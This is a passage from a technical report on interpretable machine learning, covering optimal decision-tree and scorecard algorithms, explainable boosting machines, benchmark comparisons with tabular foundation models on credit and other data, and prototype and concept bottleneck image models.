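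A wrong guess can exclude the best tree, so the result is no longer provably optimal for the original data. In practice the loss seems small. On the COMPAS and FICO records, GOSDT with guessing had similar test accuracy to a commercial optimal-tree program and reached it sooner. Its reference model had only 40 one-question trees. Rudin and colleagues report that GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find the seven-leaf FICO tree described in the previous section. A lender that already has a boosted model can use it as the reference model to find a readable replacement.

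### SPLIT

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, noticed that greedy choices do most of their damage near the top of a tree. Near the leaves, few splits remain, so a greedy choice there is usually close to the best one. Their algorithm, SPLIT, has three steps:

1. Search all combinations of questions for the first few levels, assuming that every later split will be greedy.
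2. Keep the best top section.
3. Replace the greedy branches below it with optimal ones.

A faster version, LicketySPLIT, tries each possible first question, completes the tree greedily, and keeps the question that gives the best result. It then repeats this within each branch. In the example with two drugs, it would find the right tree, because after a question about the first drug, a question about the second predicts perfectly. It could still fail if recovery depended on whether a patient took an odd number of three drugs, because after the first question no single question would help.

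For a dataset of *n* cases, LicketySPLIT needs on the order of *nk*²*d*² steps. On Washington bicycle rental records, with trees of up to five levels, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10, and LicketySPLIT about 1. The three performed similarly on test data. On the COMPAS records, the new methods were sometimes slower when *λ* was high enough to allow only very small trees, but in those cases every method finished in about a second.

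### Continuous features and the solvers of 2026

Most of these programs accept only yes-or-no features, so an analyst has to turn a number such as income into questions like "is income above £30,000?" If 5,000 borrowers all have different incomes, there are 4,999 places to put the cut-off. Keeping every cut-off makes the search very slow, and dropping some can reduce accuracy.

Even a seemingly harmless reduction in the cut points a program considers can lower accuracy. Some programs, for example, sort borrowers by income and never cut between two neighbours with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset with two features on which this rule lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. They expect larger losses with more features.

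Some newer solvers work directly with numeric features, but only for shallow trees. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) reports that Quant-BnB can't go beyond three levels and that ConTree, from 2025, can handle four on medium-sized datasets. For deeper trees, the user has to stop ConTree before it finishes, and the resulting tree can be poor because ConTree optimizes the left side fully before starting on the right.

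Kiossou and colleagues' own program, CA-ConTree, starts from the greedy tree instead. It then tries trees that depart from the greedy choices once, next those that depart twice, and so on. It always has a reasonable tree ready, and would eventually find the best one if left to run.

Several other solvers appeared in the second half of 2026. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives up exactness to build deeper trees. It uses the fact that moving a cut-off changes the number of mistakes by at most the number of people who switch sides. If the best tree with a cut-off at £30,000 makes 40 more mistakes than the best tree found so far, the program can skip every cut-off that would move 40 people or fewer to the other side. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) shrinks the problem by using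 fewer features and cases. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (November 2026) combines dynamic programming with column generation, which starts from a few candidate pieces of a solution and adds others only if they could improve it.

Rudin wrote in 2025 that programs can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Published run times support this for shallow trees with yes-or-no features, but not for exact searches over many continuous features, which still stall when trees reach around four levels.

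### What optimal trees gain over greedy ones

Babbar and colleagues cite two studies, by Demirović and colleagues (2022) and van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in which optimal trees were on average one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy trees. On some datasets the gap reached 10 points.

Kiossou and colleagues' results are similar. They gave each program up to 600 seconds on 16 public datasets and compared it with C4.5, a greedy method much like CART. These are the average accuracies on test data:

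| Program | Up to five levels | Up to six levels |
|---|---|---|
| C4.5 (greedy) | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| ConTree, often stopped early | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| CA-ConTree | 90.3% | 91.0% |

With five levels, CA-ConTree's trees beat the greedy trees on 13 of the 16 datasets, but the median gain was only about 0.7 points. The largest gains were 6.7 points for predicting from brain waves whether a person's eyes are open, and 4.5 points for identifying which scribe copied a page of a medieval Bible. An exact search can return an inaccurate tree if it is interrupted. On a dataset of dried beans, for example, ConTree was right 58.2% of the time with six levels, against 89.7% for C4.5.

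None of the 16 datasets comes from a court or a lender, and most contain physical measurements with little noise. On the Broward County records, Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between CORELS and either CART or C4.5. A court that replaces a well-tuned greedy tree with an optimal one should therefore not expect to make far fewer mistakes.

An exact search might find a smaller tree than CART does. If a CART tree performs worse than a black box, an exact search can also show, at least on the training data, whether the cause is CART or whether no small tree is good enough. For very small models, training accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on new cases. The seven-leaf FICO tree was about equally accurate on both, and on the Broward records the average gap was never more than about one point. An organisation that wants to meet Rudin's burden of proof for a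 black box would need an exact search, or a close approximation, to show that it had tested simple trees fairly.

### Listing every good tree

Experts may still dislike an optimal tree. It might use a feature that is expensive to collect, or predict a lower risk for people with more prior offences. If the program returns only one tree, the analyst has to add the objection as a constraint and run the program again, perhaps many times.

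Xin and colleagues introduced TreeFARMS in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022). It finds the whole Rashomon set of small trees, meaning every one whose objective value is within a chosen margin of the best. It searches much as GOSDT does, but discards a partial tree only if the lower bound on its objective value exceeds the best value plus that margin.

For the COMPAS records, one such list contains 1,365 trees. Rudin and colleagues describe an interactive display, TimberTrek, in which experts can browse them. To find the trees in which risk never falls as prior offences rise, a program only has to check each tree on the list. The experts can therefore state a requirement after seeing the models, without a new search. If no tree on the list meets the requirement, they know that any tree that does would be worse than the best tree by more than the margin.

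Listing all good trees takes much longer than finding one. Babbar and colleagues timed TreeFARMS against RESPLIT, their approximate version, on ten random resamples of each dataset:

| Dataset | TreeFARMS | RESPLIT |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 152 seconds | 18 seconds |
| FICO home-equity credit | 93 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Bicycle rentals | 4 hours | 3.2 minutes |

Of the 542 trees that RESPLIT returned for the FICO data, 528 were within the margin. On a dataset of spam emails, only 850 of 1,422 trees were within it, though most of the rest missed it by less than 0.01. These counts don't include good trees that RESPLIT failed to find.

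### Scorecards

For most of the history of scorecards, people made them by judgement, or by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights. Rounding can distort the risks badly. Suppose a logistic regression has a constant of −3 and gives each of three symptoms a weight of 1.4. A patient with all three has a total of 1.2 and a risk of 77%. Rounding each weight to 1 makes the total 0 and the risk 50%, because all three errors lower the total and rounding each weight separately does nothing to balance them. Rounding also turns any weight between −0.5 and 0.5 into zero, which removes that factor from the scorecard.

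A scorecard for police searches in New York shows how rounding can reduce accuracy. Researchers had reduced a regression with 7,705 variables to three reasons for a search, worth 3, 1 and 1 points. Angelino and colleagues tested this card on 325,800 stops. If officers searched everyone with at least one point, they would search over 30% of the people stopped. If they required two points, the next possible threshold, they would find less than 25% of the weapons. Rule lists from CORELS recovered at least 40% of the weapons on average while searching well under 25% of the people. Some of the card's weakness comes from dropping so many variables rather than from rounding.

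Ustun and Rudin developed methods that look for good whole-number points from the start. The earlier one, SLIM, minimises the number of mistakes plus a penalty for each feature. A lender or doctor usually wants a risk as well as a yes or no, and for that purpose they introduced RiskSLIM, which they describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2019). It minimises

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log(1 + exp(−*y*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub>)) + *C* × number of features used

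Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is person *i*'s total score, including a constant, and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first term, the logistic loss, is large when the card assigns a high probability to the wrong outcome. Each feature's points must be a whole number, typically from −10 to 10, and *C* is the penalty for each feature used. With ten features there are 21<sup>10</sup> possible cards, or about 17 trillion, before choosing the constant.

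### Cutting planes

RiskSLIM avoids checking every scorecard by using flat surfaces, called cutting planes, to put a lower bound on each card's loss. The logistic loss is shaped like a bowl, so a plane that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. RiskSLIM picks the card with the lowest bound, computes its real loss, adds a new plane that touches the bowl at that point, and repeats.

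A single symptom is enough to show the steps. Suppose three of four patients with the symptom are ill, the constant is zero, and we ignore the price per feature. The program starts at 0 points:

| Points tried | Lower bound beforehand | Real loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.693 |
| 10 | −1.807 | 2.500 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.627 |

After the program has tried four of the 21 values from −10 to 10, every other value has a lower bound above 0.563. This proves that one point is the best choice.

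With many features, choosing the next scorecard is a hard search, and it gets harder as cutting planes accumulate. RiskSLIM therefore runs a single branch-and-bound search and adds planes during it, instead of starting a new search after each plane. The search still becomes slow when there are many features.

FasterRisk, the method behind the loan card at the start of this report, gives up the proof of optimality for speed. It first finds a good small set of features with decimal weights, keeping several promising sets at each step. It then swaps features to produce other sets that do almost as well. For each set, it tries multiplying the weights by several different factors, then rounds the weights one at a time so that later choices can offset earlier rounding errors.

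The multiplier lets FasterRisk vary how much a point changes the odds. In RiskSLIM a point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, while a point on the loan card multiplies them by only about 1.5, which allows finer distinctions with the same whole numbers. FasterRisk also returns many cards for experts to choose from, and Rudin and colleagues say it usually finishes within minutes.

### A scorecard for seizures

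Doctors use a scorecard called 2HELPS2B to estimate hospital patients' risk of seizures from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Struck and colleagues built it with RiskSLIM and described it in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017).

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 |
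| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of seizure-like rhythm | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

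The name is a reminder of the items and their points, so a doctor can apply the card from memory. A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges has 2 points and a risk of 27%. If the recording also shows brief seizure-like bursts, the total rises to 4 points and the risk to 73%. A specialist has to recognise the patterns in the recording first, so the card is simple partly because its inputs already contain a great deal of expert judgement.

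### How an explainable boosting machine is fitted

An EBM uses the same small decision trees as ordinary gradient boosting, but each tree can use only one feature. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the procedure.

The program begins with the same prediction for everyone. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk of default, but half the borrowers under 25 default. A shallow tree that uses only age finds this gap, and the program raises the prediction for young borrowers by a small fraction of it. The next tree uses only income to predict the remaining errors. After going through all the features, the program returns to age and repeats the cycle many times. Taking small steps and rotating through the features keeps the program from attributing a pattern shared by two features entirely to whichever comes first.

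The result may contain thousands of trees, but all the trees for age depend on age alone, so the program can add them up into a single curve. In ordinary boosting, one tree may combine age, income and debt, so the effect of age can't be reduced to a single curve.

The program can then add terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as coloured grids. The 23 features in the FICO data form 253 possible pairs, so the program selects those that seem to help most. Finally, it repeats the fitting on different subsamples and averages the curves, which makes them less dependent on a few unusual cases. To score a borrower, it looks up one value for each feature and selected pair and adds them.

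Liyanage and Thayasivam timed EBMs with default settings on three public datasets. Fitting took 22 seconds on heart-disease records, four minutes on census records about income, and nearly eight minutes on credit-card transactions. With tuned settings, the census model took 26 seconds to fit and had the same AUC of 0.929.

An EBM comes with no proof that it is the best model of its kind, and by default it uses every feature. Someone who wants a smaller additive model can limit the number of features in advance. Rudin and colleagues report that a program called FastSparse fitted such a model to the FICO data in 3.15 seconds. The model used 11 of the 23 features and had a test AUC of 0.790.

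## How large the accuracy gap is on tabular data

Whether an additive model with an AUC of 0.790 on FICO's credit records is good enough depends on what the best black box would score on the same records. Researchers have made many such comparisons, and the results looked better for interpretable models before 2026 than they do now, mainly because the black boxes have improved.

### Comparisons before 2026

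Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues reviewed 71 clinical studies in 2019 that contained 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. Machine learning's apparent advantage came from the 137 weaker comparisons, where it was ahead by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. But the review mostly covered single trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, so it provides little evidence about modern boosting.

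In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other common models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model, for a total of 68,500 runs, and found no strict tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability on such data. This conclusion still allows for a black box being more accurate on some datasets, and it predates the strongest black boxes of 2026.

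### TabArena

The largest current comparison that includes an interpretable model is *TabArena*, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, and tables in which the answer had leaked into the features. They also removed datasets with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows, and those unsuited to a random split into training and test data, for example because the real task is to predict later cases from earlier ones. Earlier benchmarks had often used the same dataset name for tables with different features or outcomes, so their results were not comparable.

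For most methods, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They worked out the range of settings for EBMs with their developers. The leaderboard shows each method with its default settings, with the best settings found, and as a weighted combination of several fitted versions. This tuning largely addresses Rudin's complaint about poorly tuned simple models.

TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. On each dataset, the method with the lower error wins. Error is measured by AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, by log loss (which penalises confident wrong probabilities) for outcomes with several classes, and by root-mean-square error for numerical ones. If two methods have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected share of wins for A is

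1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A lead of 400 rating points predicts 10 wins for every loss, a win rate of 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, printed the full October 2026 table of 99 methods. These are some of the ratings, using the combined version of every method except the two foundation models, which ran with default settings:

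| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear models | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Linear models with only the best single settings were rated 949 overall, below an untuned random forest.

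In classification, where the model predicts a category such as default or no default, EBMs come close to boosting. Given its 98-point lead, CatBoost would be expected to beat the EBM on 64% of datasets, while XGBoost would be expected to beat the EBM on 59%. With default settings, the EBM scored 1,245, ahead of XGBoost at 1,225 but well behind CatBoost at 1,377.

In regression, where the model predicts a number, EBMs do much worse. CatBoost leads by 371 rating points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 89%, and even XGBoost with default settings had a higher rating than the tuned and combined EBM. These ratings are imprecise because they are based on only 13 datasets, and the error bar on the EBM's rating extends 190 points downwards.

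The table has no rule lists, scoring systems or single small trees, so it leaves out the models that are easiest to read. A weighted combination of several EBMs is also harder to read than one EBM. The EBM's classification rating was 1,268 with the best single settings instead of a combination.

### How large the wins are

TabPFN-3.5 leads the EBM by 605 Elo points overall, which means it would be expected to win on 97% of datasets. But Elo depends only on which method wins, so a method that was better by 0.001 AUC on every dataset would get the same rating as one that was better by 0.1.

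The table also gives improvability, which does depend on the size of the gap. It is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given method's. For classification, the averages were 9% for TabPFN-3.5, 19% for CatBoost, 22% for the EBM and 32% for linear models. For regression, they were 3%, 10%, 16% and 39%, in the same order.

A rough conversion shows what these percentages mean. Suppose the best method has an AUC of 0.900 on some dataset, which is an error of 0.100, and a root-mean-square error of £1,000 on another. A method with average improvability would then score as follows:

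| Method | AUC | Error on the numerical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.890 | £1,030 |
| CatBoost | 0.877 | £1,110 |
| EBM | 0.872 | £1,200 |
| Linear model | 0.853 | £1,630 |

On these figures, an EBM's AUC is 0.005 lower than CatBoost's and 0.018 lower than TabPFN-3.5's. The conversion is approximate, because it applies averages over many datasets to a single one, and the classification average includes a few datasets scored by log loss. In regression, CatBoost often beats the EBM, and its error is about 7% lower. That difference could matter a great deal to an insurer setting premiums, but very little to a hospital making a rough estimate of the beds it will need.

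### How a tabular foundation model predicts

The top of the table now consists of tabular foundation models. Their developers train most of them on artificial tables, in these steps:

1. A program draws a random rule for generating data, usually a network of causes and effects among invented variables.
2. The program generates a table from that rule and hides some of the outcomes.
3. A neural network predicts the hidden outcomes from the rows that remain visible, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors.
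4. The program repeats this for millions of tables.

To score an applicant, a lender gives the finished network its past borrowers, their outcomes and the new applicant's record. The network's weights don't change. If *D* is the lender's table, *x* the applicant's record and *y* the outcome, the network approximates

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *φ*) *p*(*φ* | *D*) d*φ*

where *φ* is a rule that could have generated the table. In words, the prediction averages over all the rules in the training programme's repertoire, giving more weight to those that fit the lender's records. Nobody can follow this calculation. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million weights, and each prediction also depends on the records of the borrowers in the table.

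The repertoire of artificial tables also limits the method, because Cheng and colleagues discard tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict from the features. They warn that this may make their model worse on noisy real data with weak signals, the kind courts and lenders often have.

TabArena's random splits may also favour these models. Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN-3.5, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the most accurate version won 96% of its comparisons with the best conventional method on TabArena, but only 79% on BeyondArena. Some of BeyondArena's 142 datasets require predictions for a later period or for a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Tuned neural networks trained on each dataset were still the most accurate on these two kinds of table and on very large tables. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched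 the best of these networks on the first two kinds. A lender always scores future applicants, so the BeyondArena figure is probably the better guide to what it would gain from the model.

These models may also be more complicated than most tables require. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced many of the processing layers in each of eight models with a single linear step. TabPFN-3, the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5, has 24 such layers. With only one left, its AUC fell by an average of 0.006 across 171 classification datasets, and by 0.009 on records of intensive-care patients. Across the six models of similar design, the largest average loss was 0.128, on Monk 2, the artificial dataset mentioned earlier, whose outcome follows a logical rule without noise.

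This agrees with the theory that noisy outcomes need less complexity. The shortened model is still a black box, though, because it keeps the parts that first process the table. In regression, TabPFN-3 with one layer lost 0.132 of *R*², the share of variation that a model explains. Cannistraci and Vogt suggest that the later layers refine the order of numerical predictions, a refinement that a classifier mostly doesn't need. Something similar may explain why the accuracy gap for EBMs is larger in regression.

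### Fourteen loan portfolios

Only some of TabArena's datasets resemble high-stakes decisions. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loans, with between 1,000 and 532,428 borrowers each and default rates from 6.7% to 40%. They tuned the conventional methods and ran the foundation models with default settings. These are some of the average AUCs:

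| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 0.760 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 |
| LightGBM | 0.747 |
| XGBoost | 0.725 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 |

Foundation models scored best on 57 of the 70 test splits, but the best one led CatBoost by only 0.014. Baesens and colleagues treated differences below 0.01 as too small to matter in practice. On that basis, they estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two are equivalent. The gap between CatBoost and XGBoost, both versions of gradient boosting, was larger than the gap between CatBoost and TabPFN-3.

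Logistic regression was 0.049 behind TabPFN-3, but this seemingly substantial gap doesn't show how other readable models would compare, because the 33 methods include no GAM, EBM, rule list, scoring system or optimised tree. The logistic regression was also basic. The researchers entered numbers such as income directly, so each could only raise or lower the risk in a straight line, whereas Hoadley's scorecard divides such numbers into ranges. For datasets with more than 99 features, they first blended the features into at most 99 combined ones. A logistic regression on these blends isn't readable, because the blends have no plain meaning.

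The benchmark therefore shows that black boxes beat a plain logistic regression on these loans, but not that they beat the best interpretable model, because nobody fitted one. Evidence from elsewhere suggests how well a GAM might do. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiments, a GAM closed half the gap between a linear model and the best black box. On TabArena's classification datasets, the EBM closed about three-quarters of the gap between linear models and CatBoost, measured by improvability. If either fraction held between logistic regression and CatBoost on these loans, a GAM would have an AUC of 0.73 to 0.74, or 0.02 to 0.03 below TabPFN-3. This is a guess, and the fraction could easily be different for credit.

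### Few records and rare defaults

To test how the methods perform when a lender has little data, Baesens and colleagues also reduced nine of the larger datasets in steps and ran every method with default settings. With 750 borrowers, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700, against 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000 borrowers, its lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009.

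In a second test on six datasets, they removed defaulters until defaults were very rare:

| Share of borrowers who default | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

CatBoost lost the most accuracy and ended slightly below logistic regression. TabPFN-3 is less prone than other complex models to fit the noise in a small sample, because it was trained on other tables beforehand. Its advantage is therefore largest for new loan products and for portfolios in which almost everyone repays. However, both tests used reduced versions of large datasets, and the results may differ for portfolios that are small or safe to begin with.

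Lenders sometimes need accurate default probabilities as well as a good ranking of borrowers. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. CatBoost predicted too many, by 1.27 points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08. A lender that used TabPFN-3's probabilities unadjusted would expect about 142 fewer defaults per 10,000 loans than actually occur. This wouldn't matter if the lender only wanted to accept the safest applicants, but to set interest rates or reserves, it would first have to recalibrate the model by adjusting its probabilities to match observed default rates.

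### What 0.014 of AUC is worth

An AUC gap of 0.014 means that out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the better model puts 14 more in the right order. Lenders don't decide between pairs, so the number needs translating. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 applicants would default, and that the lender accepts the 7,000 with the lowest scores. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and repayers each follow a bell curve, with the same spread. The AUC then determines how many defaulters the lender accepts:

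| Model | AUC | Defaulters among the 7,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | about 795 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | about 832 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | about 922 |

Replacing CatBoost with TabPFN-3 avoids about 37 defaults per 10,000 applications. If each default costs the lender £5,000 more than a repaid loan, the gain is £185,000. At that rate, a bank with a million applications a year would gain £18.5 million, which is too much to ignore. A credit union with 500 applications a year would avoid about two defaults. It might not be able to tell which model was better, since an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02 when the test set has 1,000 cases, 200 of them defaulters.

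The AUC also averages over every possible cut-off, whereas a lender uses only one or two. A model with a higher AUC may do no better, or even worse, at the lender's cut-off. An organisation that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model should therefore count each model's wrong decisions on recent cases, using the organisation's own cut-off.

A less accurate model also harms applicants who would have repaid, because it refuses more of them, however clear the reasons on the scorecard. Under the assumptions above, the lender accepts 7,000 people whichever model it uses, so accepting 37 fewer defaulters means accepting 37 more people who would have repaid.

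### What a fixed table leaves out

Every benchmark in this section gives each method the same finished table, so none can measure the gains Rudin reports from using a readable model to help correct the data, as in the manhole project.

TabArena's history suggests that datasets deserve close inspection. Erickson and colleagues read about each dataset and examined it by hand, which an automatic comparison of algorithms had not done. In datasets that researchers had used for years, they found leaks, duplicates and tasks that nobody really needed to solve.

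But the omission doesn't clearly favour interpretable models, since a team could use an EBM to help clean its table and then give the cleaned table to TabPFN. New data can also change the comparison. Baesens and colleagues cite research in which information about connections between borrowers substantially improved predictions. A model that handles complicated features well might benefit more from such information.

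Researchers could test whether readable models bring such gains by giving the same raw records to two groups of teams, requiring one group to work with readable models throughout, and comparing the final accuracy on new cases. None of the benchmarks here does this, so the gaps they measure apply to an organisation that uses its data table as it is, and most organisations could probably improve theirs.

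### Where the tradeoff is real

The accuracy gap is clearest for numerical outcomes. Baesens and colleagues also used seven datasets to predict how much of a loan the lender would lose after a default. TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation, CatBoost 49% and linear regression 34%. Again they tested no GAM, but TabArena's regression results suggest that an EBM would recover only part of the difference. A bank that needs accurate loss estimates has a good reason to consider a black box.

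For yes-or-no outcomes with thousands of past cases, an EBM is usually only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, and an organisation could reasonably accept that gap for a model whose curves its staff can check. The gap is larger against the newest foundation models, perhaps 0.02 of AUC, and likely more when there are few records or few positive cases. These are averages, so any one organisation may find a larger gap or none.

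No one knows in general how much accuracy is lost by simplifying further, to a five-line card or a tree with seven leaves. Models this small came close to the black boxes on rearrest and on FICO's records, but neither large benchmark includes such small models. The foundation models have therefore weakened the claim that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes on tabular data, but it is still unclear how often interpretable models fall short by enough to matter.

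Rudin's burden of proof has not yet been met in lending, because that would require a comparison with a well-built interpretable model. The comparison would take little work. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) can take only minutes to fit, and Baesens and colleagues have published their code, so another team could test EBMs and optimised trees on the public portfolios.

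## Where accuracy still costs interpretability: images, signals and raw records

The benchmarks in the previous section all start from tables with named columns. Hospitals also hold scans, recordings of heartbeats and brain activity, and years of doctors' notes. In these raw records, a single input means little on its own. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and if the camera moves slightly, every number describes a different spot. A reader would learn nothing from a rule such as "pixel 80,112 is brighter than 0.6". An EEG with 20 channels, sampled 200 times a second, produces 14.4 million numbers an hour, and a doctor reads the shape of the waves rather than any one value. In a clinical note, the word "pneumonia" doesn't by itself show that the patient has it, because it may come after "no sign of".

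Rule lists and scorecards are readable because they use few inputs. Rudin accepts that this kind of sparsity makes no sense for pixels, but argues that developers can build other forms of interpretability into an image model without losing accuracy.

The 2HELPS2B seizure card avoids the problem by having a specialist turn the EEG into six named findings before anyone adds up points. Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are designed to automate the specialist's step while keeping the final calculation readable.

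### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, where it works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds between 128 and 512 numbers that describe part of the picture.
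2. The model stores ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one cell of a training photograph, for example one showing a sparrow's head.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest cell in the new photograph. If *d*² is the squared distance between them, the similarity score is log[(*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*)], where *ε* is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite.
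4. The model multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype, or stored image patch, of that species' head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A user can compare each prototype with the matching part of the new photograph, and the model adds up these same scores to classify the bird.

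Training has three stages and doesn't require anyone to label heads or wings. The program first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to a prototype of another species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training photograph of that species, so every prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it refits the weights.

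Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard networks and compared each with the plain version, using photographs cropped around the bird:

| Network | Plain | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The gap was larger on uncropped photographs, where three prototype networks combined were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the best competing network that Chen and colleagues list. Combining three networks also triples the number of prototypes a reader would have to check.

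Later work hasn't clearly closed the gap. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on models of this type and concluded that their accuracy is still not competitive with that of black boxes. They add that the models are harder to train and that most accept only low-resolution images, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels.

### Patches that match only by the network's measure

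A prototype network compares image patches as lists of numbers that nobody can read, so it can rate two patches as similar when they look quite different to a person. Elhadri and colleagues describe an example from Kim and colleagues, in which a related model gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to patches that people may not find alike. The score doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match.

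The highlighted region can also mislead. Each grid cell draws on pixels outside its own square, so changing the background may change the score even though the display highlights the bird's head. Retraining the same model can produce different prototypes.

Researchers have tried many fixes. ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype, so a reader can work out what the patches have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture. Another method masks everything except the highlighted part during training and penalises the model if the match changes.

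ProtoPDebug lets people flag prototypes that shouldn't count, then retrains the model without them. Elhadri and colleagues give an example where this would help, a prototype model for skin lesions that had learned to recognise coloured patches found only in photographs of benign lesions. A dermatologist can spot that mistake in the prototypes, which is an advantage over a plain network. But human feedback can also reduce accuracy, because people may reject unexpected features that predict well.

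### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses names where a prototype network uses pictures. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A network *g* estimates the probability that each concept is present, and a second, usually simple model *f* predicts the outcome from those probabilities alone. Developers often train the two together by minimising

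loss(*y*, *f*(*g*(*x*))) + *λ* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> loss(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>, *g*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*))

Here *x* is the image, *y* the outcome and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> an expert's label for concept *j*. A larger *λ* gives more weight to predicting the concepts correctly. Someone has to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive when it requires a radiologist. Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on knee X-rays and bird photographs.

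A doctor who disagrees with a concept can correct it and let the model recompute the prediction. A prototype network offers nothing as direct.

The main objection is concept leakage, where the concept probabilities carry information unrelated to the concepts. Suppose the network gives two patients probabilities of 0.80 and 0.99 for a bone spur. A reader would take both to mean that a spur is present. But if the second model gives this concept a weight of 10, the difference of 0.19 adds 1.9 to the log odds, enough to raise a patient's risk of severe disease from 50% to 87%. During training, the network can learn to use such differences to pass on anything that helps predict the outcome, including signs of which machine took the X-ray.

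Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a doctor agrees with the model that the first patient has a spur and changes 0.80 to 1, the predicted risk rises from 50% to 88%.

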